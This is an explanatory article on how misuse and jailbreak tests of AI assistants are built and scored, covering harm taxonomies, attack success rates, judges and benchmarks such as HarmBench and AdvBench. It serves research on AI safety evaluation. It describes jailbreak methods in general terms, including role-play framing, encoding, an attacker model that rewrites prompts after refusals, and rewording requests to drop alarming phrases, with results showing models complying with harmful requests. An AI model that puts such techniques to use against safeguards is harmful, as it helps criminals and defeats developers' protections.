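# Testing frontier AI assistants for misuse across harm categories: phishing, malware, misinformation and privacy violations

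## What a misuse test of an AI assistant measures

A misuse test of an AI assistant measures how often the assistant helps with tasks that could hurt people. Evaluators list harmful tasks, such as writing a phishing email or a piece of malware, and try to get the assistant to carry them out. They then report the share of attempts that succeed, overall and for each category of harm. This is usually called red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find or measure its weaknesses. Evaluators focus on frontier assistants, which are general-purpose chat and agent models among the most capable available at the time.

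Misuse tests exist because AI assistants are general-purpose. A model that can draft a bank's reminder to its customers can also draft a fake one. Developers therefore publish usage policies and train their models to decline requests that break them. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, in which developers fine-tune a model on judgements about which answers are better, along with safety examples and findings from earlier red-teaming, so that it recognises and declines harmful requests. Many developers also filter the model's inputs and outputs. Protections trained into the model or added around it are called safeguards. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, recommends rewriting each line of a usage policy as a requirement that someone can check. For example, a ban on using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement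 that the safeguards stop users from doing so, ideally specifying which attackers the developer has in mind.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) that models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply once someone reframes the request or adds text to it. An input or conversation designed to get that result is called a jailbreak. It might present the request as role-play, encode it, or argue for it, while the underlying task stays the same. Because any jailbreak technique can be used with any harmful task, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) keeps the harm and the technique strictly separate, so the results form a grid. Each cell holds one model's results in one harm category, sometimes for a single attack method.

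In early red-teaming, people typed attacks by hand before a model's release, and one collection from Anthropic holds 38,961 of them. In 2023 Zou and colleagues published an automated attack together with AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, and other groups followed with their own lists and scoring rules. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine distinct set-ups in the papers they surveyed, too different for the results to be compared. In 2024 they introduced HarmBench, a shared set of 510 harmful tasks, and used it to test 18 attack methods against 33 models. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues ran five existing safety benchmarks on 24 prominent models because published results were patchy; GPT-4o, for example, had none on any of the five. By 2026 there were ongoing public testing efforts. The research organisation FAR.AI runs an AI Security Leaderboard limited to weapons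 of mass harm and offensive hacking, and the industry consortium MLCommons published the first full results of its broader jailbreak benchmark in October.

### Refusal, capability and harm

The attack success rate in a misuse test mostly measures a model's safeguards rather than how dangerous the model is. For example, one of HarmBench's tasks is to write a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. If the model produces code that doesn't run, Mazeika and colleagues still count the attack as a success because the model clearly tried. They chose this rule to separate what a model can do from how well its safeguards hold. Under it, a weak model with no safeguards would score close to 100%, while a highly capable model that refuses everything would score zero.

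When a scoring rule requires a working result, the success rate in a misuse test also reflects the model's capability. HarmBench found that, for most tasks, larger models in the same family were no easier or harder to break than smaller ones. On copyright tasks, however, success rates rose in the largest models. The scoring rule for those tasks required the actual protected text, which small models probably couldn't reproduce.

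Capability tests need a different procedure from safeguard tests. To measure capability, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to maximize the model's performance by adjusting prompts, adding supporting software or fine-tuning the model. To test safeguards, it advises giving a red team a fixed goal, realistic conditions and about the resources a real attacker would have. The two kinds of result should be reported together because, as Maple and colleagues point out, a system that does nothing is trivially safe.

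A misuse test is even further from measuring harm in the world. A phishing email harms nobody until someone sends it, it gets past a spam filter, and a reader types in a password. The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes public-safety harms in general as the end of a chain of tasks, only some of which a model makes easier, and notes that criminals may already have tools that suit them better. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-team exercises for stopping as soon as harmful text appears, and says the reports rarely compare that text with what a motivated person could have managed with an ordinary web search. That comparison would show the model's "uplift". A success rate doesn't, because it counts an answer that repeats the first page of search results the same as one that would save a criminal a month of work.

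### The steps of a test

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows the whole sequence in its tests of three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The evaluator begins by choosing harm categories. The full list is the test's taxonomy, and Franco used ten categories split into 55 subcategories; "cybersecurity", for example, covers malware, exploits and phishing, while "privacy" covers doxxing and the misuse of surveillance. (HarmBench has seven categories, cut along different lines.)

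Each category is then represented by objectives, which are specific harmful tasks. Franco used 7,826 objectives, with between 28 and 599 per subcategory. Maple and colleagues used 264, with 24 for each of eleven hazards. A category score covers only the objectives written for that category.

The evaluator then turns each objective into attempts. A careful test starts with plain requests, without jailbreaks, to establish a baseline rate of unsafe responses. Maple and colleagues put the same requests to eight models plainly and then under jailbreaks, and the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Without the baseline, a reader would attribute the whole 18.65% to the jailbreaks, although plain requests alone produced more than half that rate. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under jailbreaks than without them. Those models may have been robust, failed to understand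 the disguised requests, or reacted to the form of a jailbreak regardless of its content. Scoring errors could also explain the result.

Franco's attempts ranged from fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, to loops in which a second language model rewrote the prompt in response to the target's refusal. The attacking model had no refusal training in effect, because an attacker that refused to write attack prompts would have made the target look safer than it was.

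The settings used to collect responses can affect a test's results. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length at which evaluators cut off a model's reply could shift success rates by up to 30% under the scoring rules then common, so they fixed it at 512 tokens (word fragments).

A judge then marks each response 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The judge may be a person, a rule, a trained classifier or another language model. Franco used five models from five companies and required four to agree. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that one attack's success rate dropped from 96.0% to 2.7% when a language model following stricter criteria replaced a keyword rule.

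What remains is to add up the ones and zeros.

### Attack success rate

The standard summary is the attack success rate, or ASR. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a single objective *y*, an attack method *g* and a target model *f*:

ASR(*y*, *g*, *f*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *c*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *y*)

The attack method produces *N* test cases, *x₁* to *x_N*. The model's response to each is *f*(*xᵢ*), cut off at the fixed length. The judge *c* compares each response with the objective and returns 1 or 0. The attack success rate (ASR) is the mean of these values, and averaging it over objectives gives the ASR for a category or a whole benchmark.

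Take an invented test with two categories, ten objectives in each, and three attack attempts per objective.

| | Phishing | Malware | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Successes when asked plainly, once each | 1 (10%) | 0 (0%) | 1 (5%) |
| Attack attempts | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Successful attempts | 9 (30%) | 9 (30%) | 18 (30%) |
| Objectives with at least one success | 6 (60%) | 3 (30%) | 9 (45%) |

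A phishing objective on which one attempt in three works has an attack success rate (ASR) of 33%. The average ASR is 30% over the ten phishing objectives and also 30% over the ten malware objectives, but the successes are distributed differently. The phishing successes are spread over six objectives, while the malware successes all come from three objectives where every attempt works. In the same sixty responses, the share of objectives on which at least one attempt works is therefore 60% for phishing and 30% for malware.

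Both figures are called the attack success rate (ASR), but Franco divides by attempts, while Nguyen and colleagues divide by objectives. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) remark that the term is misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, when researchers usually compute a share of objectives. A percentage is close to useless without its denominator, especially because a share of objectives rises as the attacker gets more tries.

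The overall share of objectives lost can also mislead, because it depends on how many objectives each category contains. If the evaluators had written forty malware objectives instead of ten, and the assistant had lost twelve of them, the same 30%, the overall share would have dropped from 45% to 36% (18 of 50). The assistant would have looked safer even though the rate in each category was the same.

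### One failure or a rate

Some red-teaming aims only to find out whether a certain failure can happen at all, and one good example is enough to show that it can. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism of success rates. The team can try anything, follow hunches, drop what doesn't work and stop at the first success. This gives the developer a concrete fault to fix, but it doesn't show how often the fault occurs, because the team chose attempts that seemed promising and may not have counted the unsuccessful ones.

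Estimating how often an attack succeeds takes more discipline than showing that it can succeed. The evaluator has to set the objectives and the number of attempts beforehand, and count every failed attempt. The same records can serve both purposes and leave very different impressions. Against Opus 4.8, Franco's fixed disguises produced 80 confirmed harmful answers in 46,956 attempts, which shows that the method can work and gives a success rate of 0.17%.

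A modest benchmark can provide useful evidence about common failures but next to none about very rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of test prompts. A run of 138 prompts with no harmful answers halves the odds that the rate is 1%, and a run of 458 cuts them to a tenth. If the possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, a run of 520 prompts, the length of AdvBench, with no harmful answers multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. Whether a model can produce a given output under any method of asking is a separate question, on which one reproduced example is strong evidence but a test that finds none is almost worthless.

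Kaur calculated these figures by assuming that the prompts are roughly independent, but prompts in existing lists tend to be less so. Nguyen and colleagues used only 50 AdvBench requests, which earlier researchers had selected to remove duplicates and near-duplicates.

In the same paper, Kaur cautions that a harm rate depends on the attack method, the scoring rule, the kind of attacker assumed and how the evaluator samples responses, as well as on the model. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. The invented 30% above is the rate for those objectives under that attack with that judge, and it doesn't mean that 30% of the criminals who try will succeed.

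### Model or product

Interpreting any result also requires knowing what system the evaluators tested. Most tests use a programming interface (API), which lets software query a model directly, thousands of times if necessary. The public typically uses the same model through a finished product, such as a chat app, where the company may have added standing instructions, filters and account checks. The AI Security Institute's principles distinguish between safeguards that stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of a system and safeguards that stop them from accessing it at all. A test run from an approved account may not test the access safeguards.

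The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside a product. Which of these tests matters depends on what the attacker can reach. All eight systems in the MLCommons test have open weights, so anyone can download them and run them without a company's filters. That makes the bare model a realistic target. Maple and colleagues expect systems with added guardrails to perform better than bare models, but they have not yet published results that show this.

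An API test may not measure the model alone either, because a provider can run filters behind the interface, and from outside a blocked request may look much like a refusal. Franco's results show how much this can matter. Under the strongest attack, Fable 5 gave a confirmed harmful answer on 5.0% of objectives and Opus 4.8 on 8.5%. But Fable 5 returned a response to only 56.1% of those attempts, against 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts each model did answer, the rates were 9.7% and 10.1%. A company choosing which model to offer its customers would want the first pair of rates, since a request that gets no reply does no damage. The second pair, which differ very little, would be more useful to a researcher asking whether Fable 5's answers had become harder to corrupt.

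## Where the harm categories come from

Evaluators take their harm categories from AI developers' usage policies, laws and regulations, and hazard standards that industry groups agree on. Many also borrow categories from older benchmarks, which usually drew on the same sources. The choice of categories limits which harms a test can find.

### Usage policies

Developers train their models to decline requests that break their usage policies, so those policies are an obvious source of harm categories. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues collected the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI and used GPT-4 to combine them into one summary. Several of the researchers used the summary as a guide while writing tasks by hand, choosing ones they thought would break laws or widely held norms. They also drew on research about malicious use, and settled on seven categories of harm: cybercrime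 and unauthorized intrusion; chemical and biological weapons and drugs; copyright violations; misinformation and disinformation; harassment and bullying; illegal activities; and general harm.

The last two categories are catch-alls. Illegal activities range from fraud to human trafficking and violent crime, while general harm includes graphic content, unsafe practices and privacy violations. Some of the boundaries between categories are odd. For example, encouraging self-harm counts as harassment, but encouraging suicide counts as an illegal activity.

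*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) bases its harm categories on the policies of one company, OpenAI. It has 100 harmful tasks, ten in each of ten categories: harassment and discrimination, malware and hacking, physical harm, economic harm, fraud and deception, disinformation, sexual and adult content, privacy, expert advice, and government decision-making. Expert advice, such as tailored legal or medical advice, is on the list because OpenAI's policies restrict it.

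### Laws and regulations

*HarmBench* and *JailbreakBench* start from company rules. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) adds government ones. Its research team read eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and China, along with 16 policies from nine AI developers. They went through them line by line, listed each specific risk and merged entries that described the same risk in different words. For example, OpenAI's policy restricts tailored legal, medical and financial advice, and Google's policy for its Gemma models bans unlicensed practice in those fields, so the team treated these as shared risks. Google also mentions accounting and government services, which the team listed separately. The team did not use language models for this work because it feared they would invent entries.

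This produced 314 narrow categories. The team grouped them into 45 broader ones, then into 16, and finally into four: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) wrote 5,694 prompts for *AIR-Bench 2024* to cover all 314 categories. They also used the 45 middle-level categories to check what earlier benchmarks had left out. HarmBench covered 12 of the 45, and SALAD-Bench, which merges eight older benchmarks, covered 32. None of the three benchmarks they checked tested automated decision-making, such as having a model decide who gets a loan, although regulators in all three jurisdictions name it as a risk. A low count isn't necessarily a fault, because Mazeika and colleagues designed HarmBench to look for malicious use, and a bank that lets a chatbot assess loans may intend no harm.

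Turning a law into a list of harm categories takes judgement. AIR 2024 matches 23 of its 45 categories to EU regulations, but only seven to binding requirements in the EU's AI Act. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng et al.) counts 11 categories that the same Act treats as high-risk or unacceptable. European and American government texts tend to describe risks in general terms, while company policies often go into more detail.

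None of the eight government documents is a treaty. International conventions ban chemical and biological weapons, but HarmBench's category for these weapons came from company policies and research papers.

### Industry standards and merged lists

Companies and researchers can also agree on a list of harm categories. MLCommons did this for AILuminate, a safety benchmark that tests models with plain requests. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) write in *AILuminate Security* that the consortium aims to create measures that become industry standards because a broad group has agreed on them. AILuminate's hazards include violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, privacy harms, hate, sexual content and specialized advice. The benchmark scores the content of each response, regardless of the user's intent.

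Other researchers build a list by merging existing ones. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) started with the categories from ten earlier datasets and split up vague ones such as "illegal activities". They then used GPT-4 to sort the old requests into the new categories. Four researchers reviewed the requests that didn't fit, added or split categories, and repeated the process until all four agreed the list was complete. The final list has 44 categories: five for hate speech, 19 for help with crimes or civil wrongs, 15 for potentially inappropriate topics and five for unqualified advice.

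In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined all these kinds of source, comparing safety standards, including AILuminate, with the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic and with earlier benchmarks. They kept the categories that came up repeatedly and merged near-duplicates, which left 15 categories and 57 subcategories. This is a sensible way to find what the sources agree on, but a new kind of misuse that appears in only one source is likely to be left out.

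### The same act in different categories

Two benchmarks can test phishing but report it under different headings. The table below shows how six lists of harm categories classify four kinds of misuse. One list belongs to the networking company Cisco, which runs a public leaderboard of attacks on AI models and uses 96 narrow labels for its multi-turn tests. Another comes from Franco's study at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*.

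| List | Phishing | Malware | Misinformation | Privacy violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (Mazeika and colleagues) | Not named; fraud and scams are under illegal activities | Cybercrime and unauthorized intrusion | Misinformation and disinformation | General harm |
| JailbreakBench (Chao and colleagues) | Privacy | Malware and hacking | Disinformation | Privacy |
| SORRY-Bench (Xie and colleagues) | Fraud, scams and deception | Malware code generation | Split between fake news, conspiracy theories and false common knowledge | Mainly personal identifiable information violations |
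| HarmProfile (Ma and colleagues) | Fraud and deception | Cyber offense | Misinformation | Privacy |
| AI4I (Franco) | Cybersecurity, paired with ransomware | Cybersecurity | Information and political | Privacy and data |
| Cisco, narrow labels | Phishing | Malware and viruses; ransomware operations | Misinformation; disinformation | Personal information; surveillance; stalking |

Phishing's category varies the most. Ma and colleagues group it with forgery and market manipulation. Franco groups it with ransomware and lists fraud in another category. Chao and colleagues have a category for fraud and deception but put the task of writing a phishing email under privacy. All of these choices are defensible, since a phishing email is a lie that a criminal uses to get someone's password, often to break into an account.

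Sources classify privacy harms less consistently than the table suggests. HarmBench has no category called privacy, so its seven category averages don't include a privacy score. Ma and colleagues and Franco classify doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them) as a privacy violation, while AIR 2024 puts it under harassment.

These choices change category averages even when every response stays the same. In a hypothetical test with 20 objectives for each of five kinds of task, an attack succeeds on two malware, two exploit, eight phishing, three scam and three forgery objectives.

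| | Cybersecurity | Fraud | All objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing counted as cybersecurity | 12 of 60 (20%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |
| Phishing counted as fraud | 4 of 40 (10%) | 14 of 60 (23%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

The model looks weaker on cybersecurity than on fraud when phishing counts as cybersecurity, and moving phishing to fraud reverses the order. The share of all objectives lost remains 18%, but an overall score that weights the two categories equally would fall from 17.5% to 16.7%.

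The choice of category can have a large effect on benchmark scores. One of JailbreakBench's ten privacy objectives is a phishing email, which alone accounts for ten percentage points of a model's privacy score. In Franco's first results, scored by a panel of three judges in June 2026, about 11.5% of phishing and ransomware attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded. This was the highest rate of any subcategory, compared with roughly 4% for cybersecurity as a whole. If Franco had counted that subcategory as fraud, Opus 4.8 would have looked safer on cybersecurity and less safe on economic crime.

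How finely researchers divide a harm also affects its weight in an overall score. AIR 2024 pairs each kind of privacy violation with each kind of sensitive data, such as health or location records, so 72 of its 314 entries concern privacy. Privacy would make up 23% of a score that weighted every entry equally. It makes up 10% of JailbreakBench, and SORRY-Bench's category for personal information makes up about 2% of that benchmark.

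### How categories are inherited

Most researchers take their harm categories from an existing taxonomy. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers for *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) and found that 53 reused an existing taxonomy, four proposed their own and 19 used none. Their search required words such as "framework" or "taxonomy", so papers without any taxonomy may be underrepresented.

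The main argument for reusing harm categories is that it makes results comparable. When Goel and colleagues added jailbreaks to AILuminate, they kept its hazards, its grading scale and a version of its evaluator. They use the term "Resilience Gap" for the drop in safe responses between the baseline test and the test with jailbreaks. If they had also changed the hazards, they couldn't have told how much of the gap came from the jailbreaks. A shared list also makes it harder for a developer to leave out the categories where its model does badly.

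A reused list can go out of date, however. OpenAI rewrote its usage policies in January 2024 and removed its specific provisions on military uses and on depicting violence. Zeng and colleagues found that two later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10% of military requests, and they linked this to the new policy. That link is doubtful because one of those versions came out in November 2023, before the policy changed. Either way, a benchmark that still counts military requests as violations no longer tests whether OpenAI's models follow OpenAI's rules.

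The laws behind harm categories can also change. Four of the AIR 2024 categories concern harm to workers, such as excessive surveillance. The team found them only in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The harms are still real, but an evaluator can no longer cite a rule in force as the reason for including them.

Gaps in harm categories can also recur across studies that use the same tool. Some researchers decide whether an attack succeeded by using OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier that flags harmful text but has no category for misinformation. When Wan and colleagues compared it with human labels, it missed 35 successful attacks, 23 of them in response to misinformation requests. A researcher who relied on the tool would therefore undercount misinformation without having chosen to leave it out.

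Even a very long list may miss harms that no institution has written down. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes this criticism of AIR 2024. It notes that the taxonomy needs regular updates but doesn't specify which risks might emerge outside official frameworks. The paper also credits AIR 2024 with making clear whose values define harm, which is harder to tell when a list has passed through several benchmarks.

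Those values can be particular to one company or government. Xie and colleagues point out that OpenAI's guidelines allow advice on adult content, while Anthropic's do not. In their tests, GPT-4 answered most such requests and the Claude models refused most of them. Counting GPT-4's answers as failures would mean judging OpenAI by Anthropic's rules. The problem is more serious with government lists. Chinese regulations include "subverting state power" among the risks, and AIR 2024 says that enforcing some of these categories amounts to censorship. A model that refuses every request in such a category would score well on a benchmark that treats all refusals as safe.

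Drawing harm categories from many sources reduces the influence of any one company. For example, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* lists 11 kinds of harassment, and no company's policy mentions more than six of them. The list doesn't specify which of the 11 a model should refuse to help with, so evaluators who reuse such a list still have to decide which categories suit the model they are testing.

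### Broad and narrow categories

A model's average result for a broad category can hide a specific weakness. Zeng and colleagues found that models in 2024 refused hate speech more consistently than any other category. Within it, models mostly refused to attack people for their age, but many did attack people over gender, occupation or genetic information. Claude 3 Haiku refused most kinds of political persuasion but often wrote political advertisements. Newer models will have different weaknesses, but an average can hide those too.

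Broad legal categories are also a problem because their meaning depends on where the user lives. Xie and colleagues note that hate speech can be a crime in Germany, while the First Amendment often protects it in the United States. A score for "illegal activities" therefore combines requests that are illegal almost everywhere with some that are illegal only in certain countries.

A broad category may also include more than the test covers. In their main experiments, Ma and colleagues ran each of their 23 models on one subcategory per category, and tested only nine models on all 57 subcategories. For the other 14 models, the score for fraud and deception comes from a single kind of fraud. Even subcategories can be too broad. Franco's "phishing/ransomware" covers both a deceptive email and a program that locks up someone's files, so the 11.5% doesn't show which of them Opus 4.8 was more likely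 to produce.

Narrow categories avoid much of this, and they let a company ignore the ones that don't apply to its product. But each one usually contains few objectives. SORRY-Bench has ten per category, not counting reworded versions. If a model complies with three of ten, its compliance rate is 30%, but treating those ten as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 60%. AIR-Bench has about 18 prompts per narrow category, but many are the same request rewritten in dialect or with an appeal to authority, so they are far from independent.

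With dozens of small categories, some will look bad by chance. Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests in every category. In a category with ten independent requests, the probability that it complies with three or more is about 7%. Across 44 such categories, about three would show a compliance rate of 30% or higher. An evaluator looking for the model's worst category would find one of these, even though the model is no weaker there than elsewhere.

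Narrow labels can also split a single crime across several categories. Someone who emails ransomware to a hospital is using phishing, social engineering and malware, and Cisco has separate labels for all three and for ransomware. If a test gives each objective only one label, the evaluator has to choose, and the other categories lose a relevant case.

Cisco's leaderboard also has broader labels, with 21 types of content and four general categories. Keeping several levels is useful because narrow results can be combined into broad ones. If readers have the result and narrow label for every objective, they can move phishing from fraud to cybersecurity and recalculate both averages. They can't work out how the model did on phishing from the broad averages alone.

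## How the harmful requests in each category are chosen

A category such as misinformation covers countless possible requests, and a test contains perhaps ten or a hundred of them. Ideally these would be a random sample from a known population. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of the harmful requests that people send to a deployed assistant. With such samples, a higher success rate for misinformation than for malware would mean that the model complies with a larger share of the misinformation requests it gets than of the malware requests.

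Researchers usually write the harmful requests themselves or take them from older lists. A category's success rate therefore depends on what they consider a typical harmful request. It also depends on how hard the requests are, which researchers rarely try to equalise between categories. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to setting a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another.

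### HarmBench's selection rules

Mazeika and colleagues wrote HarmBench's candidate objectives by hand, then put them through several checks. One was for dual-use requests, which may serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. An encryption function, for example, can protect a company's files or go into ransomware. Developers are unlikely to stop a model from writing one, so a model that does so hasn't failed. The team went through the candidates several times, removing or rewriting any that many people might want for harmless reasons. This makes compliance easier to interpret. But criminals can send dual-use requests too, and a test without them doesn't measure how a model handles them, an omission that matters most in computer security.

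The team also checked whether a search engine could meet an objective just as well as a model, in which case the objective failed the check. For example, published papers already explain how to make certain illegal drugs, but it is much harder to find a page that compares several of those methods and shows which is easiest to carry out at home. Mazeika and colleagues didn't require every objective to pass, because developers may want a model to refuse even when the answer is easy to find online, but they made sure that many would, mainly by adding context.

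HarmBench has 200 standard objectives, 100 about copyright, 110 that come with an image and 100 that come with a passage of text. One objective with a text passage gives the model a profile of an invented voter, including her job, hobbies and voting history, and asks for a personal email persuading her that a political party stuffed ballot boxes. Because the email has to fit this profile, no web page contains it, and the profile also makes it clearer what a full answer would look like.

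To test the idea, a researcher who had worked on HarmBench spent 10 minutes searching Google for 20 randomly chosen objectives from each of three lists. The searches found answers for 55% of the objectives from the older MaliciousInstruct list, 50% of those from AdvBench and none of HarmBench's contextual ones. With only 20 objectives per list, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 70% for AdvBench and as high as 16% for HarmBench's contextual objectives. Even so, the gap is too wide to be luck. But the team modelled HarmBench's 200 standard objectives on AdvBench and similar lists, so many of those are probably as easy to look up as AdvBench's.

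Attacks succeeded considerably more often on the contextual objectives than on the others, although the contextual ones had more potential for harm. A category's results therefore depend partly on what share of its objectives come with context. If half of the misinformation objectives come with context and none of the malware objectives do, misinformation may look less well protected for that reason alone.

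Finally, the team set aside 100 objectives for development and 410 for testing, with roughly the same mix of types and subjects in each set. Researchers may tune an attack or a defence on the development set, but not on the test objectives or any request that means the same thing. Otherwise they could tailor a method to each test objective by hand and report a success rate it would not reach on new ones. The whole list is public, so the rule relies on researchers to comply voluntarily.

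### AdvBench and its near-duplicates

AdvBench had no such checks for duplicates or dual use, but researchers still use it often. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) describes it as a de facto standard. *For Research Purpose Only* (November 2026) used a 50-request subset of AdvBench as its main benchmark because that subset was the most common choice in earlier work on attacks that don't need access to a model's internals.

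Many of AdvBench's 520 requests are nearly the same. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) converted each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar each pair was, with 1 meaning identical. More than 45% of the requests had a near-copy at a threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% had one at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of the requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Duplicates made up only 16% of HarmBench's standard objectives at the same threshold. When Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of near-copies in AdvBench, using a threshold of 0.9, they had 207 left.

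Near-duplicate requests give some harms extra weight. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted 24 requests about bombs in AdvBench, so a model that has learned to refuse bomb requests gets credit for that 24 times. The 50-request subset avoids most of this repetition but has only a handful of requests for each kind of harm.

AdvBench has no category labels either. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, sorted 50 AdvBench requests into categories by keyword and spot-checked the results. Another group, described in the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), sorted AdvBench into eight categories of its own, including one for bombs or explosives. Any success rate for "AdvBench malware" therefore depends on how the researchers sorted the requests.

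Some requests are also too vague to test much. *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* (2024) gives the example of a request for a fake news article that could cause panic. The request names no event, place or audience, so a model could comply with a silly, harmless story.

These weaknesses spread when researchers build new lists from old ones. Golchin and Wetter found that 25 of the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, a later benchmark, came directly from AdvBench. When a model gets similar scores on both, the agreement is partly due to these shared requests.

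### Objectives in the training data

A public list can also end up in a model's training data. The model may then learn to refuse those particular requests without getting better at refusing others like them. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a company that tests one version of a system on a benchmark and then, without the evaluators knowing, trains the next version on it. The evaluators repeat the same test, but the two results are no longer comparable. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that newer models have inevitably seen some public data.

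Some researchers deliberately train on some public objectives and hold others back for testing. *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (2024) used ten AdvBench requests to develop a defence and the other 510 to test it. If 45% of the requests have a near-copy, the two sets are probably not fully separate, because four or five of any ten picked at random will probably have a near-copy in the test set.

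Checking for exact matches doesn't solve this. *HARC* (2026), which presents a method for training models to refuse harmful requests, checked its training data against its test prompts. One dataset, used to train a rival method for comparison, covered the same topics as the tests but shared no exact prompt with them. This rules out direct copying, but the dataset could still contain reworded test prompts. HarmBench's ban on training with requests that mean the same thing as its test prompts is stricter, but much harder to verify.

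Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by keeping their objectives private, but then nobody outside can check whether the objectives are any good, and published lists have needed checking.

### Harmless requests in harmful categories

Chu and colleagues built a list of 160 questions, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. They picked questions from earlier datasets, removed duplicates and irrelevant ones, and used a language model to generate more. Two people then checked that each question violated the policy for its category. They left out child endangerment because they considered such questions off limits, so the list can't measure how well models are protected in that area.

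The researchers first asked nine models the questions without jailbreaks. The baseline rates ranged from 3% for illegal activities to 94% for failing to disclose the use of AI. Privacy and disinformation were both 8% and malware was 15%, but political activities reached 86%. Chu and colleagues noted that although OpenAI explicitly banned political activities, jailbreaks in that category still succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

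Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political questions with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. One of those two asked whether the model could suggest policy proposals for a candidate's campaign, while the policy banned things like campaign material aimed at specific demographic groups. Many of the questions began with "can you", so a model could truthfully say yes and ask for more details. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation and responded in some way to the other nine. So a model can follow the policy quite well and still have a high success rate in this category.

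The adult content category, with a baseline of 83%, had similar problems. One question asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

A high baseline rate doesn't prove that the requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues suggest that companies put less effort into categories that seem less harmful, or accept some violations to keep their models useful, which may well be true of some of these categories. The judge could also be counting harmless answers as successes. The quickest way to find out is to read the requests and a sample of the answers.

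The results contain another clue. In six categories, including political activities and adult content, the average jailbreak succeeded less often than simply asking.

| Chu and colleagues' categories | Average baseline rate | Average rate under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Six with the highest baselines | 85% | 67% |
| Other ten | 15% | 46% |
| All sixteen | 41% | 54% |

If models already answer most of the questions, a jailbreak can add little, and it can even backfire, as it did with three models in the MLCommons test. Including the six categories also raises the average baseline from 15% to 41%, a figure that suggests the models had very weak safeguards.

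Chu and colleagues' questions are still in use. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares automated judges on a dataset built from 260 questions, some from their list and the rest from JailbreakBench.

### Requests that are too blatant

Requests can also be so openly criminal that they make a model look safer than it is. Golchin and Wetter found that AdvBench and HarmBench rely heavily on phrases such as "steal confidential information" and "without getting caught". Few criminals would use such phrases with a system that might refuse them. The researchers had a language model rewrite the requests without these phrases while keeping the aim and the details. Across ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, the average success rate on AdvBench was 3.86% with the original wording and 87.54% with the new one. On HarmBench, the original requests succeeded 10.55% of the time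 and the rewritten ones 79.10%.

Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models were mostly reacting to the alarming words. Their experiment only partly supports this, because the rewriting also moved some requests into invented settings such as a game world. This is a familiar way to disguise a request, and it probably accounts for some of the increase. Still, the increase was large enough to show that a low baseline on these lists is poor evidence of how a model would treat someone who had the same aim but worded the request tactfully.

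### One objective per category

Even a well-written objective can't represent a whole category. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation on six models, using one objective for each of seven subcategories of harm. In the breakdown by category, the attack succeeded on all six models for every objective except the one about biological weapons, where it failed on GPT-5.2, so the success rate was 83% for weapons and 100% for everything else.

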